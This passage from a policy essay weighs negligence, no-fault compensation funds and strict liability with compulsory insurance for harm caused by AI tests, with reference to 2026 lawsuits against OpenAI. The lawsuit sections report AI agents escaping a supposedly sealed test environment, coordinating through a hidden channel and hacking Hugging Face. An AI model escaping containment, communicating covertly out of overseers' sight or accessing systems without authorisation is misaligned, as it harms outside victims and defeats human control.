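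Courts can help by ordering disclosure. American claimants can already demand internal documents once they have sued, but they first need to know whom to sue and have enough facts to start a case. Even a state may struggle to get information before suing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge in a lawsuit can penalise a company for withholding evidence, but a small claimant would have to pay lawyers and experts to work out what was missing.

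Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself. In 1863 an English court allowed a claim by a man hit by a barrel of flour that had fallen from a warehouse window. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. The same inference might seem to apply when a model escapes from an environment its tester had described as sealed.

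Whether an escape suggests carelessness depends on how often models escape from careful testers. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI could argue that reasonable care would not have revealed it. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which helps a claimant show that OpenAI knew of the danger. But if other laboratories have similar records despite taking precautions, an escape is weaker evidence of carelessness. A claimant could then argue that running such a test at all was careless.

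A stronger fix is to make the tester prove that it was careful. Germany's highest civil court did this for manufacturers in 1968, after a farmer's chickens died from contaminated vaccine. The farmer had no way of knowing what had gone wrong in the manufacturer's laboratory, so the court required the manufacturer to show that it was not to blame. For an AI test, that rule would deal with the victim's lack of evidence and reward testers who keep good records. It would also come close to strict liability when the tester can't explain its own system, because even a careful tester would have to pay if it couldn't prove it had been careful. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have gone that far.

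### When several companies share the work

A test may involve one company that built the model, another that built the test environment and a third that supplied the computers. Each can blame the others, especially after a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction, and one of them had hit a companion in the eye. Because the companion could not tell whose shot it was, the court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. That ruling helps a victim who cannot show which company caused the harm, but only if the victim can show that every company was careless.

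A 1944 ruling went further by allowing an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of a patient while he was unconscious. He had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it, so the court left them to explain what had happened. An outsider harmed by a laboratory's AI test knows about as little as that patient did. But courts have seldom extended the ruling beyond medicine, and companies in a contractual chain don't all control the test the way a surgical team controls an operation.

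Once a victim has proved that two companies negligently caused the same harm, California lets her collect all her financial losses from either of them. The companies can then argue about who should bear the cost. This rule helps her if the company that built the test environment has few assets she can collect and the AI developer is rich.

### Making the developer answer for its agent

Victims could avoid much of this argument if the law treated a developer like an employer. An employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents acting for people and companies. They argue that because a program has no intentions for a court to examine, the law should use objective standards, such as reasonable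 care, and hold the people and companies behind the program responsible.

A court would still need a way to decide whether the program had behaved carelessly. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott, another law professor, proposed comparing an automated system with a reasonable person doing the same job. If a human courier would have seen the pedestrian and stopped, the robot was negligent and its supplier pays. The court can decide this without examining the software. The comparison also works for some hacking tests, because a human security tester who left the agreed target and broke into another company would plainly be at fault. It works less well for tasks that no person could do.

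Under the employer model, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would still pay when its agent behaved badly. This is awkward for defenders of fault, because protecting careful testers was one of the main reasons for preferring fault. Developers might also try to avoid liability by borrowing an argument from employers, who usually don't pay when an employee abandons the job to pursue his own purposes. A developer could argue much the same about an AI model that left its test environment.

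California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, restricts how defendants can respond to claims that AI caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 removes one defence without making anyone liable. The claimant must still prove every part of her case, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. In the dental practice's case, the tester could not escape responsibility by arguing that the model decided to do it, but could argue that no reasonable tester would have expected the model to find that flaw. Both arguments may rest on much the same facts, so the law's effect will depend on how firmly judges distinguish them.

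### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST sued OpenAI and its non-profit foundation in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to communicate and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

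LASST's case relies on California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, rather than on negligence, although a negligence claim would concern many of the same facts. The Act prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing somebody else's computer to be accessed. Because carelessness is not enough to break this law, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards against hacking and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

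LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. This may not be enough, because the anti-hacking law requires knowledge, and OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face. LASST's best answer is the series of warnings in May and June, but a judge could find that OpenAI ignored clear warnings and still lacked the knowledge the law requires.

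The anti-hacking law lets the owner of the affected computers or data sue for damages. LASST owns neither, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful or unfair business practices. Private claimants under that law can get court orders and recover money or property that the defendant took from them, but not damages. LASST asks for an order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It also seeks its legal fees, but Hugging Face would receive nothing. An order limited to "knowing" access might also do little about an escape that OpenAI discovers a week later.

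To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it lost its own money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and Bot Mutiny reported that it had given three briefings. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue a health insurer after diverting staff time to counter one of the insurer's policies. OpenAI may reply that LASST chose to take an interest in an attack on somebody else.

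OpenAI has publicly called the intrusion "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

Two more cases followed in November. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that developers have no reliable way to control their systems, and they too ask for a court order. If they are right about control, they have a good argument that running the tests is itself unreasonable, but they would struggle to show that any particular extra precaution would have prevented the harm.

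Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, which broadly means interfering with the safety or comfort of a community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, impose penalties and make it give up profits from the risky parts of its business. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI. Bonta's allegations about missing safeguards and overlooked warnings would fit easily into a negligence claim, but he is not seeking damages for any victim.

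A lawsuit by a victim over its own losses would be a better test of fault-based liability. Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons why it had not acted. It still has time to sue, since California's anti-hacking law gives the owner of a hacked system three years to do so.

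## The case for a no-fault compensation fund

With a no-fault fund, people harmed by AI tests would not have to prove that somebody was careless. Tran compared sandbox terms and found none that requires the state to pay. Tran makes a detailed case for a state-backed fund covering harm from sandbox tests, which would run alongside strict liability and be modelled on the programmes that many countries use to compensate people injured by vaccines.

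Tran leaves the fund's design open, saying the best one will differ between countries, and calls the argument "primarily conceptual" because AI sandboxes are too new to have produced much data. A shorter companion paper, Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), lists some unanswered questions, including whether the fund should add to lawsuits or replace them, how much governments can afford, and how to split the cost with industry.

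### Tran's reasons for a state-backed fund

Tran starts from the premise that a government that runs a sandbox helps to create the risk. It sets the test conditions and can waive fines, because it expects the public to benefit from AI. Sousa Antunes (2023), in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a Portuguese law under which the state must compensate people who bear a special and abnormal burden for the public good. One Portuguese court found that the owner of birds slaughtered for public health reasons had suffered special damage, because every consumer benefited but only the owner lost the birds. A pedestrian injured in an approved test of a delivery robot is in much the same position.

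But a sandbox can also reduce risk, since some firms would otherwise test without supervision. And nobody expects the state to pay for every crash by a driver it has licensed. The argument for public funding is strongest when the government has relaxed a safety rule for the test, which the EU's sandboxes do not allow. It does not apply to hacking tests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies ran themselves.

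Tran also argues that victims often can't prove fault. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) examines three invented accidents in which AI products harm outsiders, and attributes the difficulty of proof to features such as opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning. Fault can be hard to prove even when everyone agrees the system made an error, as a medical example in Holm, Stanton and Bartlett's *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) shows. Suppose two diagnostic systems each recognise 97% of patients with a certain cancer. They will probably miss different patients, so a woman whose cancer was missed by one system can't prove that system was substandard by showing that the other would have caught it.

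These are good reasons to drop the fault requirement, but strict liability drops it too. Tran objects that strict liability is unjust when a developer could not have predicted or controlled what its system did. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer at least chose to run the test. A fund has a clearer advantage when there is nobody to sue because the tester is bankrupt or unknown. EU countries already have bodies that compensate people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

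Some evidence suggests that people harmed by AI usually go uncompensated. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in only 65 (6.13%) of the AI incidents it studied, and AI companies paid in 53 of those 65. But its examples include a settlement over DoorDash's tipping practices and a court award over Google's autocomplete suggestions, which have little in common with experimental deployments. The count would also exclude confidential settlements, and some of the incidents may not have caused a loss that money could repair.

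Tran also worries that full liability could keep small firms out of sandboxes, especially in poorer countries, and leave AI to a few rich companies. Tran cites the American vaccine industry as a precedent. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus drove manufacturers out of the market, and by 1984 only one US company still made the vaccine. AI companies have not left the market in this way, and Tran acknowledges that there is no clear evidence so far that liability rules have held back innovation.

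When a small firm can't pay, a fund compensates the victim, but it may also make the firm less careful. A start-up with $100,000 already has too little reason to avoid causing a $1 million accident, because it can't lose more than it has. If a tax-funded scheme covered the full $1 million and charged the start-up nothing, the start-up would no longer risk losing even its $100,000.

Tran also expects a fund to make the public more willing to accept AI tests and companies more willing to admit what went wrong. That is plausible, but a company that admits to an accident may still face fines, bad publicity and lawsuits from state officials. A fund could rely less on companies' goodwill by making disclosure a condition of joining. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposal for such a fund, which would cover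 self-driving car crashes. Manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in programmes to improve their designs.

### How the US vaccine injury programme works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and it opened in 1988. It has paid out more than $4 billion, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025).

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25 per dose. The manufacturer pays the tax and can pass it on in the price.

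The programme uses a table of recognised injuries for each vaccine, with the period in which the first symptoms must appear. For the seasonal flu vaccine, for example, the table includes Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, if it begins 3 to 42 days after the injection. A claimant whose illness fits the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and she wins unless the government shows that something else did.

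People with other injuries can still claim, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused the harm. They need a medical theory of how it could do so, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between injection and injury. The effects must have lasted more than six months, unless the patient died or needed surgery in hospital.

People who believe they have suffered one of these extremely rare injuries can take their claims to a special tribunal, often called the vaccine court (CBS News, *Vaccine court*, 2026). Officials known as special masters decide the cases without a jury. Claims are against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. The programme pays claimants' reasonable legal fees even if they lose, as long as they claimed in good faith and had a reasonable basis, so people with uncertain cases can find a lawyer.

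Successful claimants can recover medical costs and lost earnings. The 1986 Act capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and did not link the cap to inflation. In 1986, that sum was worth roughly $750,000 in today's money.

The programme also limits lawsuits. For all but the smallest claims, an injured person has to apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. She can go to court if she rejects the tribunal's decision, or if the special master takes more than 240 days to reach one. But the Act protects manufacturers from claims over unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that this bars every claim that a manufacturer should have designed its vaccine more safely.

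A similar shield would be hard to justify for AI tests. It would block the claim that the company should have designed its system more safely, which might be one of a victim's main complaints. Regulators review evidence of a vaccine's safety before it reaches the public, whereas companies often test AI systems because they don't yet know how safe they are.

### What could replace the table of injuries

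The vaccine table is possible because doctors have given a small number of products to millions of people and recorded what followed. AI tests involve many different systems, which often change between tests, and the harm can range from a broken wrist to a stolen password. A fund for AI tests would therefore have to start without a settled list of injuries.

Haykel suggests a schedule of payments for each category of harm, such as unauthorised transactions or disruption to a business. This would make awards predictable, but it wouldn't serve the main purpose of the vaccine table, which is to settle whether the product caused the injury. A dental practice might know that the schedule awards $5,000 for each day of closure and still be unable to show that an AI test caused it to close.

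Holm and colleagues would ask whether the outcome of a patient's care was both unexpected and harmful. New Zealand's accident scheme uses a similar standard for medical treatment, covering injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it. This standard helps a patient whose doctor followed bad advice from an AI system, because the patient wouldn't have to show why the system gave it or whether the doctor should have noticed. It helps a bystander less, because any injury from a stranger's AI test is unexpected and the dispute would be about whether the AI test caused it.

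An AI fund could instead use time limits, as the vaccine table does. Testers would register the place and time of each public trial, and the fund would presume that a trial had caused an injury if the injury happened at that place and time. If a pedestrian reported that a delivery robot had knocked her down on a certain street at 3 p.m., and a company had registered a trial there from 2 to 4 p.m., the company would have to show from its logs that its robot was not involved. This presumption would help most when several companies were testing similar robots and the victim couldn't tell them apart.

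Because a hacking test can't be identified by its physical location, the fund could send technical traces of an intrusion, such as the network addresses involved, to every registered tester and require each to search its records within a few days. Hugging Face knew of its break-in several days before OpenAI did, and a compulsory search might have identified the source sooner. It would also have given a victim with less expertise than Hugging Face a way to find out whether an AI test was responsible. Someone would have to stop competitors and criminals from misusing the traces. A tester that kept poor logs might also find nothing, so the fund could presume that a tester with missing logs was responsible.

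A table of recognised injuries could develop later if somebody collected the necessary facts. Haykel recommends a national system for reporting incidents and pilot funds in narrow fields, such as AI agents that handle money. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* similarly calls for a system to investigate accidents in medicine and for collective compensation through insurance or funds.

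Also, a minister with the power to change an AI table could widen it out of hostility to AI companies or narrow it to please them. The US health secretary can add injuries to the vaccine table or remove them by regulation. Aboulenein's *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* reports that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, has launched a push on vaccine injuries.

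### Who would pay in and who could claim

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose compensation funds modelled on the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. The funds would cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, because courts generally don't hold people liable for it. They would also compensate people when a lawsuit was too complex or expensive to be worth bringing. AI companies would pay in advance, with separate funds for different industries.

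Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also change negligence law. Under a well-known American formula, a defendant was careless if the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) was greater than the cost of a precaution (B), or P × L > B. They would add the social value of AI innovation (U) to the cost of the precaution, so that a developer was careless only if P × L > B + U.

Suppose a $10,000 precaution would have removed a 1% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000, so under the usual formula the developer was careless to leave the precaution out. If a court also counted $15,000 for the value of the innovation, the total cost of the precaution would be $25,000, which is more than the expected loss, and the victim would lose her case. She might then get nothing from the fund either, because the harm was foreseeable.

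Holm and colleagues limit their proposal to AI systems that advise doctors and other health professionals. Sousa Antunes proposes funds for the systems that EU law classes as high-risk, arguing that people should not have to bear a loss just because society has decided to accept the danger. A narrower European design would also use the AI Act's high-risk category but pay only for physical and psychological injury, which would avoid disputes over the value of damaged property.

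| Fund | Who pays in | Who may claim | Can victims still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran's sandbox fund | The state, perhaps with industry | People harmed by sandbox tests | Yes, if it runs alongside strict liability as proposed |
| Guarantee funds for unforeseeable harm | AI companies, according to risk | Victims who can't realistically win in court | Yes, until they accept an award |
| Medical AI fund | The state, AI makers or both | Patients with an unexpected harmful outcome | Perhaps, if a health professional was clearly careless |
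| High-risk AI funds | EU public funds, at least in part, and companies operating AI | People harmed by high-risk systems | Lawsuits remain for other AI systems |
| High-risk fund for injuries only | AI providers, or distributors if the provider is outside the EU | Injured people and some relatives of those killed | Yes, for property and financial losses |

Most of these funds would not have compensated the victims of the 2026 hacking tests, because the tests did not take place in sandboxes or hospitals, and a general model undergoing a hacking test is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee funds might have paid, on the grounds that the claims were too complex or costly to pursue in court. To help such victims, a government would have to define eligibility by the activity, for example by covering any loss that an AI system causes outsiders while its developer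 is testing it.

### Taxes, flat levies and risk-rated levies

Paying for the fund from taxes is the simplest choice, because the fund can start before anyone has worked out what each tester should contribute. Taxpayers would then be subsidising testers, which Tran accepts, describing the sandbox fund as a form of innovation subsidy. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) is more doubtful about using public money for AI harm in general, because companies could keep the profits while the public paid for the losses. Tran makes an exception for activities in which the government is closely involved, including sandboxes.

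The exception justifies a public contribution, but not necessarily one that covers the whole cost. A company that hopes to sell delivery robots has more to gain from a successful trial than the average taxpayer. The state could pay a fixed share of each award, or subsidize only small firms' contributions. It could instead pay only when losses exceed what the industry has paid in, as governments do under some nuclear accident schemes.

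Under a flat levy, testers fund the compensation in equal shares, regardless of how much harm each causes. Suppose 100 testers each run one trial a year and the fund pays out $1 million, so the levy is $10,000 per trial. If 50 careful testers cause $100,000 of the harm and 50 careless ones cause $900,000, everyone pays $10,000, although the average harm is $2,000 per careful tester and $18,000 per careless one. If the careful testers can leave, they will, and the levy for the rest will rise to $18,000. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour compulsory membership for this reason.

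A risk-rated levy would charge the two groups $2,000 and $18,000, but the fund would have difficulty telling them apart beforehand. Haykel points out that there is too little data on harm from AI agents to set contributions accurately, and a company running its first trial has no record of losses. The fund could begin by rating precautions it can inspect, such as isolating the test environment from the internet and keeping someone on duty to stop the run. It could give past losses more weight as they accumulated.

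The US vaccine programme originally taxed each vaccine according to its estimated risk, from 6 cents a dose for a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine to $4.56 for the one that also covered whooping cough. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents per disease. A flat tax matters less for vaccines because regulators control their quality closely. AI testers have more freedom to choose their precautions, so a levy that ignored those choices would miss a chance to make tests safer.

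An AI fund would also need something other than doses to tax. Distance driven is a reasonable basis for taxing cars, but the number of test runs would be a poor basis for taxing AI laboratories. A $1 levy on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would have raised about $141,000, and a company could reduce its bill by combining several short runs into one long one. A levy on computing power would be harder to avoid, but it would charge the same for a harmless maths test as for a hacking test that used the same amount of computing power.

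### Recovering money from careless testers

A fund financed by a flat levy can still hold careless testers responsible if it has the right to recover its payouts from them. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Sousa Antunes would give his funds the same right, and Holm and colleagues suggest it for cases where poor design or manufacture of an AI system caused the harm.

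In the earlier example of the woman with a broken wrist, the fund would pay her $20,000 and then sue the robot company if it had skipped the brake check. She would have her money while the fund argued about fault, and the fund would have better lawyers and more experience with similar cases than she would. If the court valued her whole loss at $30,000, the law could let the fund claim the full $30,000 and pass the remaining $10,000 to her.

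Recourse, which lets the fund recover its payments from careless testers, brings back the disputes that a no-fault fund is supposed to avoid. Erdélyi and Erdélyi mention critics who see little practical difference between litigation and an insurance scheme that has to investigate who was responsible. A fund could limit these disputes by pursuing only large losses or obvious failures, such as ignoring an alarm. Recourse might also discourage testers from admitting mistakes, unless the fund recovered less from those that reported promptly. The fund can recover nothing from a careless tester that has no money, so other contributors or taxpayers bear the loss.

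### What victims give up

No-fault funds often pay less than a successful lawsuit would. They may cap awards or exclude small losses and some kinds of harm. Victims also lose the publicity of a trial, which may matter to someone who wants a company to explain itself.

The bargain can still be good. Suppose the woman with the broken wrist has an even chance of winning $30,000 in court, and her lawyer would keep a third of it. Her expected payment from suing is $10,000, half of what the fund offers. But a man who needs $2 million of lifelong care and has an email proving the company knew its brakes were faulty would do much better in court than with a fund that paid at most $500,000.

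Under the approach that Erdélyi and Erdélyi borrow from Pearl, victims can choose between an award and a lawsuit, because they give up the right to sue only when they accept an award. For the choice to be fair, the fund would have to tell victims what it had learned about the test before they decided. US states with no-fault car insurance instead allow lawsuits when an injury is severe enough or the costs pass a set amount. Either rule would leave testers exposed to some of the largest claims, which limits how much a fund can help small firms.

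A fund's terms can also become less generous after victims have lost the right to sue. New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974, bars people from suing for injuries it covers. Reforms in 1992 required patients injured by treatment to show a medical error, which brought back something close to a fault test. That requirement lasted until 2005. A law creating an AI fund could guard against this by restoring the right to sue for any type of harm the fund stopped covering.

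## The case for strict liability with mandatory trial insurance

Supporters of strict liability think that a company that chooses to run a test and hopes to profit from it should pay for any harm the test causes, however careful the company was. They would also make insurance compulsory, so that there is money to compensate people who are harmed and so that an insurer prices the risk before the test starts, while the company can still change its plans.

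### Why a careful tester should pay

English and American courts already impose strict liability for some dangerous activities. The rule goes back to an English case from the 1860s, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The judges held that anyone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that lawyers could use this rule against a company that loses control of software it meant to keep isolated. The rule doesn't apply to common activities, but Desai thinks lawyers could make a strong case that rogue AI doesn't count as one. That argument would be weaker for delivery robots once they are common.

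Strict liability also affects how many tests a company runs. Under a fault-based rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however many risky tests it runs. The Future of Life Institute holds that general-purpose AI endangers other people even when its developer takes proper care (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*). If so, only a rule that makes careful developers pay too will push them to do less of whatever causes the harm. But some tests produce safety knowledge that benefits everyone, and a company that pays for all the harm while capturing only part of the benefit may run too few of them.

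Fernandez adds that judges are badly placed to decide how much care a general-purpose system requires, because no accepted standards exist and even machine learning experts struggle to explain what such systems do. Under strict liability, judges don't have to decide this. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, rejects the complaint that this is unfair to developers, arguing that they would only pay for the harm they cause and the risks they generate.

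These arguments have not persuaded most lawyers. The legal scholar Anat Lior, who favours strict liability, said in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the approach is "not popular right now". Those who disagree with her would rely on negligence or product liability law.

### Why insurance needs strict liability behind it

A liability policy pays only what the insured company legally owes. If the law requires proof of fault, an injured pedestrian must still show that the robot company was careless, and the company's insurer has good reason to dispute that. Compulsory insurance would then help her collect compensation only after she had proved her case.

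Under fault-based liability, the premium would also be too low. Suppose a year of robot trials is likely to cause $100,000 of harm, but victims can prove fault for only a fifth of it. The insurer expects to pay $20,000 and will base the premium on that, so the premium leaves out the other $80,000. More generally, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned a group advising California on AI policy that insurance without liability is unlikely to make companies bear their own costs. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain applications.

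Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Such a policy would be little use to an agency that learns of a breach 83 days later, after the test has ended, so trial insurance would have to cover claims made after the trial. It would also have to pay victims even when the tester had broken the policy's conditions, for example by switching off an alarm it had promised to keep on. The insurer could then recover the money from the tester.

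### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

The most detailed version of this model is the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which asked the European Commission to propose a new law. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The proposal focuses on "operators", who control the risk from an AI system. One type runs the system and benefits from it, and the other continuously supplies its data and technical support. A company testing its own delivery robot would probably be both. Under Article 4, operators of high-risk systems would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if they showed that they had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously. The only defence would be force majeure, such as a natural disaster. Operators would also have to carry insurance up to the maximum compensation the law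 allowed.

This would have helped some victims that the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out. Companies could claim as well as individuals, and Article 2 covers some harm other than injury or property damage, if it causes a verifiable economic loss. A company that spent $200,000 on investigators after an intrusion could at least have argued that it was owed compensation.

But strict liability would apply only to systems on an official list, which the Commission would review at least every six months. For everything else, Article 8 presumes that the operator was at fault unless it proves otherwise. A general model taking a hacking test might well not have been on the list, so its developer would have had to prove that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and kept it up to date. This rule is easier for a victim than ordinary negligence, though a developer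 with good records could still win.

Parliament recognised that a new system might hurt people before it was classified. An unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm would still come under strict liability. If the Commission then listed it, the listing would date back to the first such incident. The operator might not have bought insurance by then, so Parliament suggested that special compensation funds could cover these cases. It opposed a permanent, publicly funded EU scheme.

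The compensation limits were low. An operator would owe at most €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for property damage and economic loss, shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of the system. If a driverless minibus injured four people and each lost €1 million, each would get €500,000. The text's justification for the low ceiling is that the law deals with harm to a single person, which is hard to reconcile with making several victims share.

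Voss (2020), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, proposed leaving insurers to develop suitable cover, citing good experience with regulatory sandboxes in financial technology. In the adopted text, Parliament instead warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce one-size-fits-all policies at disproportionately high prices, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better policies.

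In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a fault-based law, the AI Liability Directive, and promised to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after it took effect. That promise lapsed when the directive was withdrawn. In 2025 Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, again recommended strict liability for high-risk AI in a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee.

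### American proposals

The Future of Life Institute has narrowed its proposals for strict liability since 2023. In its earlier paper, it proposed the rule for general-purpose systems trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, sets the threshold a thousand times higher and covers only catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

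The model bill covers developing and training an AI model as well as releasing it, so it would apply to a disaster caused by a test that escaped the laboratory. The woman with the broken wrist and the dental practice could not use the bill. They would depend on existing law, which the bill leaves in place, or on a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). The companion bill would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

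The catastrophe bill does not require insurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a single failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb, which is a likely reason for the omission. But without insurance, strict liability for a $50 billion disaster can pay victims no more than the developer's assets are worth.

Bills in Congress also focus on who can sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another Senate bill would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach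 of warranty, including for purely financial harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

Bills that would require AI developers to buy insurance are much harder to find. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, and Illinois will add compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft federal framework from June, would similarly require published safety plans, incident reports and audits, backed by civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Neither the state laws nor the federal draft sets aside money for victims.

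### Compulsory cover for clinical trials

Regulators can make cover a condition of running an experiment, as they already do for drug trials in the EU. Article 76 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating people harmed by taking part in a trial. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and must suit the nature and extent of the risk. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution behind the trial, must use that system and include proof of cover in its application. Article 29 requires researchers to tell participants about the compensation before they agree to join.

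The AI Act's rules for real-world testing require a test plan and informed consent but not trial insurance. Some AI trials need it anyway, because Article 69 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation imposes a similar requirement on clinical investigations of devices, and an AI system that diagnoses patients can count as a device.

Germany goes further than the EU minimum. Section 40a of its Medicines Act requires the sponsor to hold insurance that pays for death or injury even if nobody is liable. The amount must be proportionate to the risk, with at least €500,000 available for each participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work. Someone left severely disabled at 25 could easily lose more than that. The insurer's payment reduces her claim for damages only by the amount paid, so she can still sue for the rest, but she would need a defendant who is legally liable.

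New Zealand compensates people injured in clinical trials differently depending on who the trial mainly benefits. Its public accident scheme generally covers injuries from medical treatment. Under section 32 of the Accident Compensation Act 2001, however, a patient who has agreed in writing to join a trial is covered only if an ethics committee has approved the trial and is satisfied that it is not mainly for the benefit of the product's manufacturer or distributor. Patients in commercial trials have to seek compensation from the sponsor, and ethics committees expect the sponsor to offer at least as much as the public scheme. Taxpayers and levy payers therefore cover injuries from research in the public interest but not from a company's product development. A government could draw the same line for AI tests, though a hacking test that helps a developer sell a safer model would be hard to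 classify.

Clinical trial insurance mostly protects participants, whom the sponsor has examined and can count. An insurer covering a robot trial would have to estimate how many strangers will encounter the robot, and for a hacking test it couldn't even predict which country the victims would be in. Drug trials show that compulsory insurance can work as a condition of running a trial, but they are less useful as a guide to pricing harm to outsiders.

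### Compulsory cover for driverless cars

California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests a driverless car on public roads. It can do this with insurance, proof that it has enough money of its own, or a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't. An ordinary California driver needs only $30,000 of cover for injury to one person.

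California has adopted the mandatory insurance in this model but not the strict liability. The insurance guarantees money for compensation, but a cyclist hit by a test car still has to prove carelessness or a defective product, or persuade the manufacturer to settle.

Section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay for injury or property damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. Under section 5, the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install a vital software update, the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

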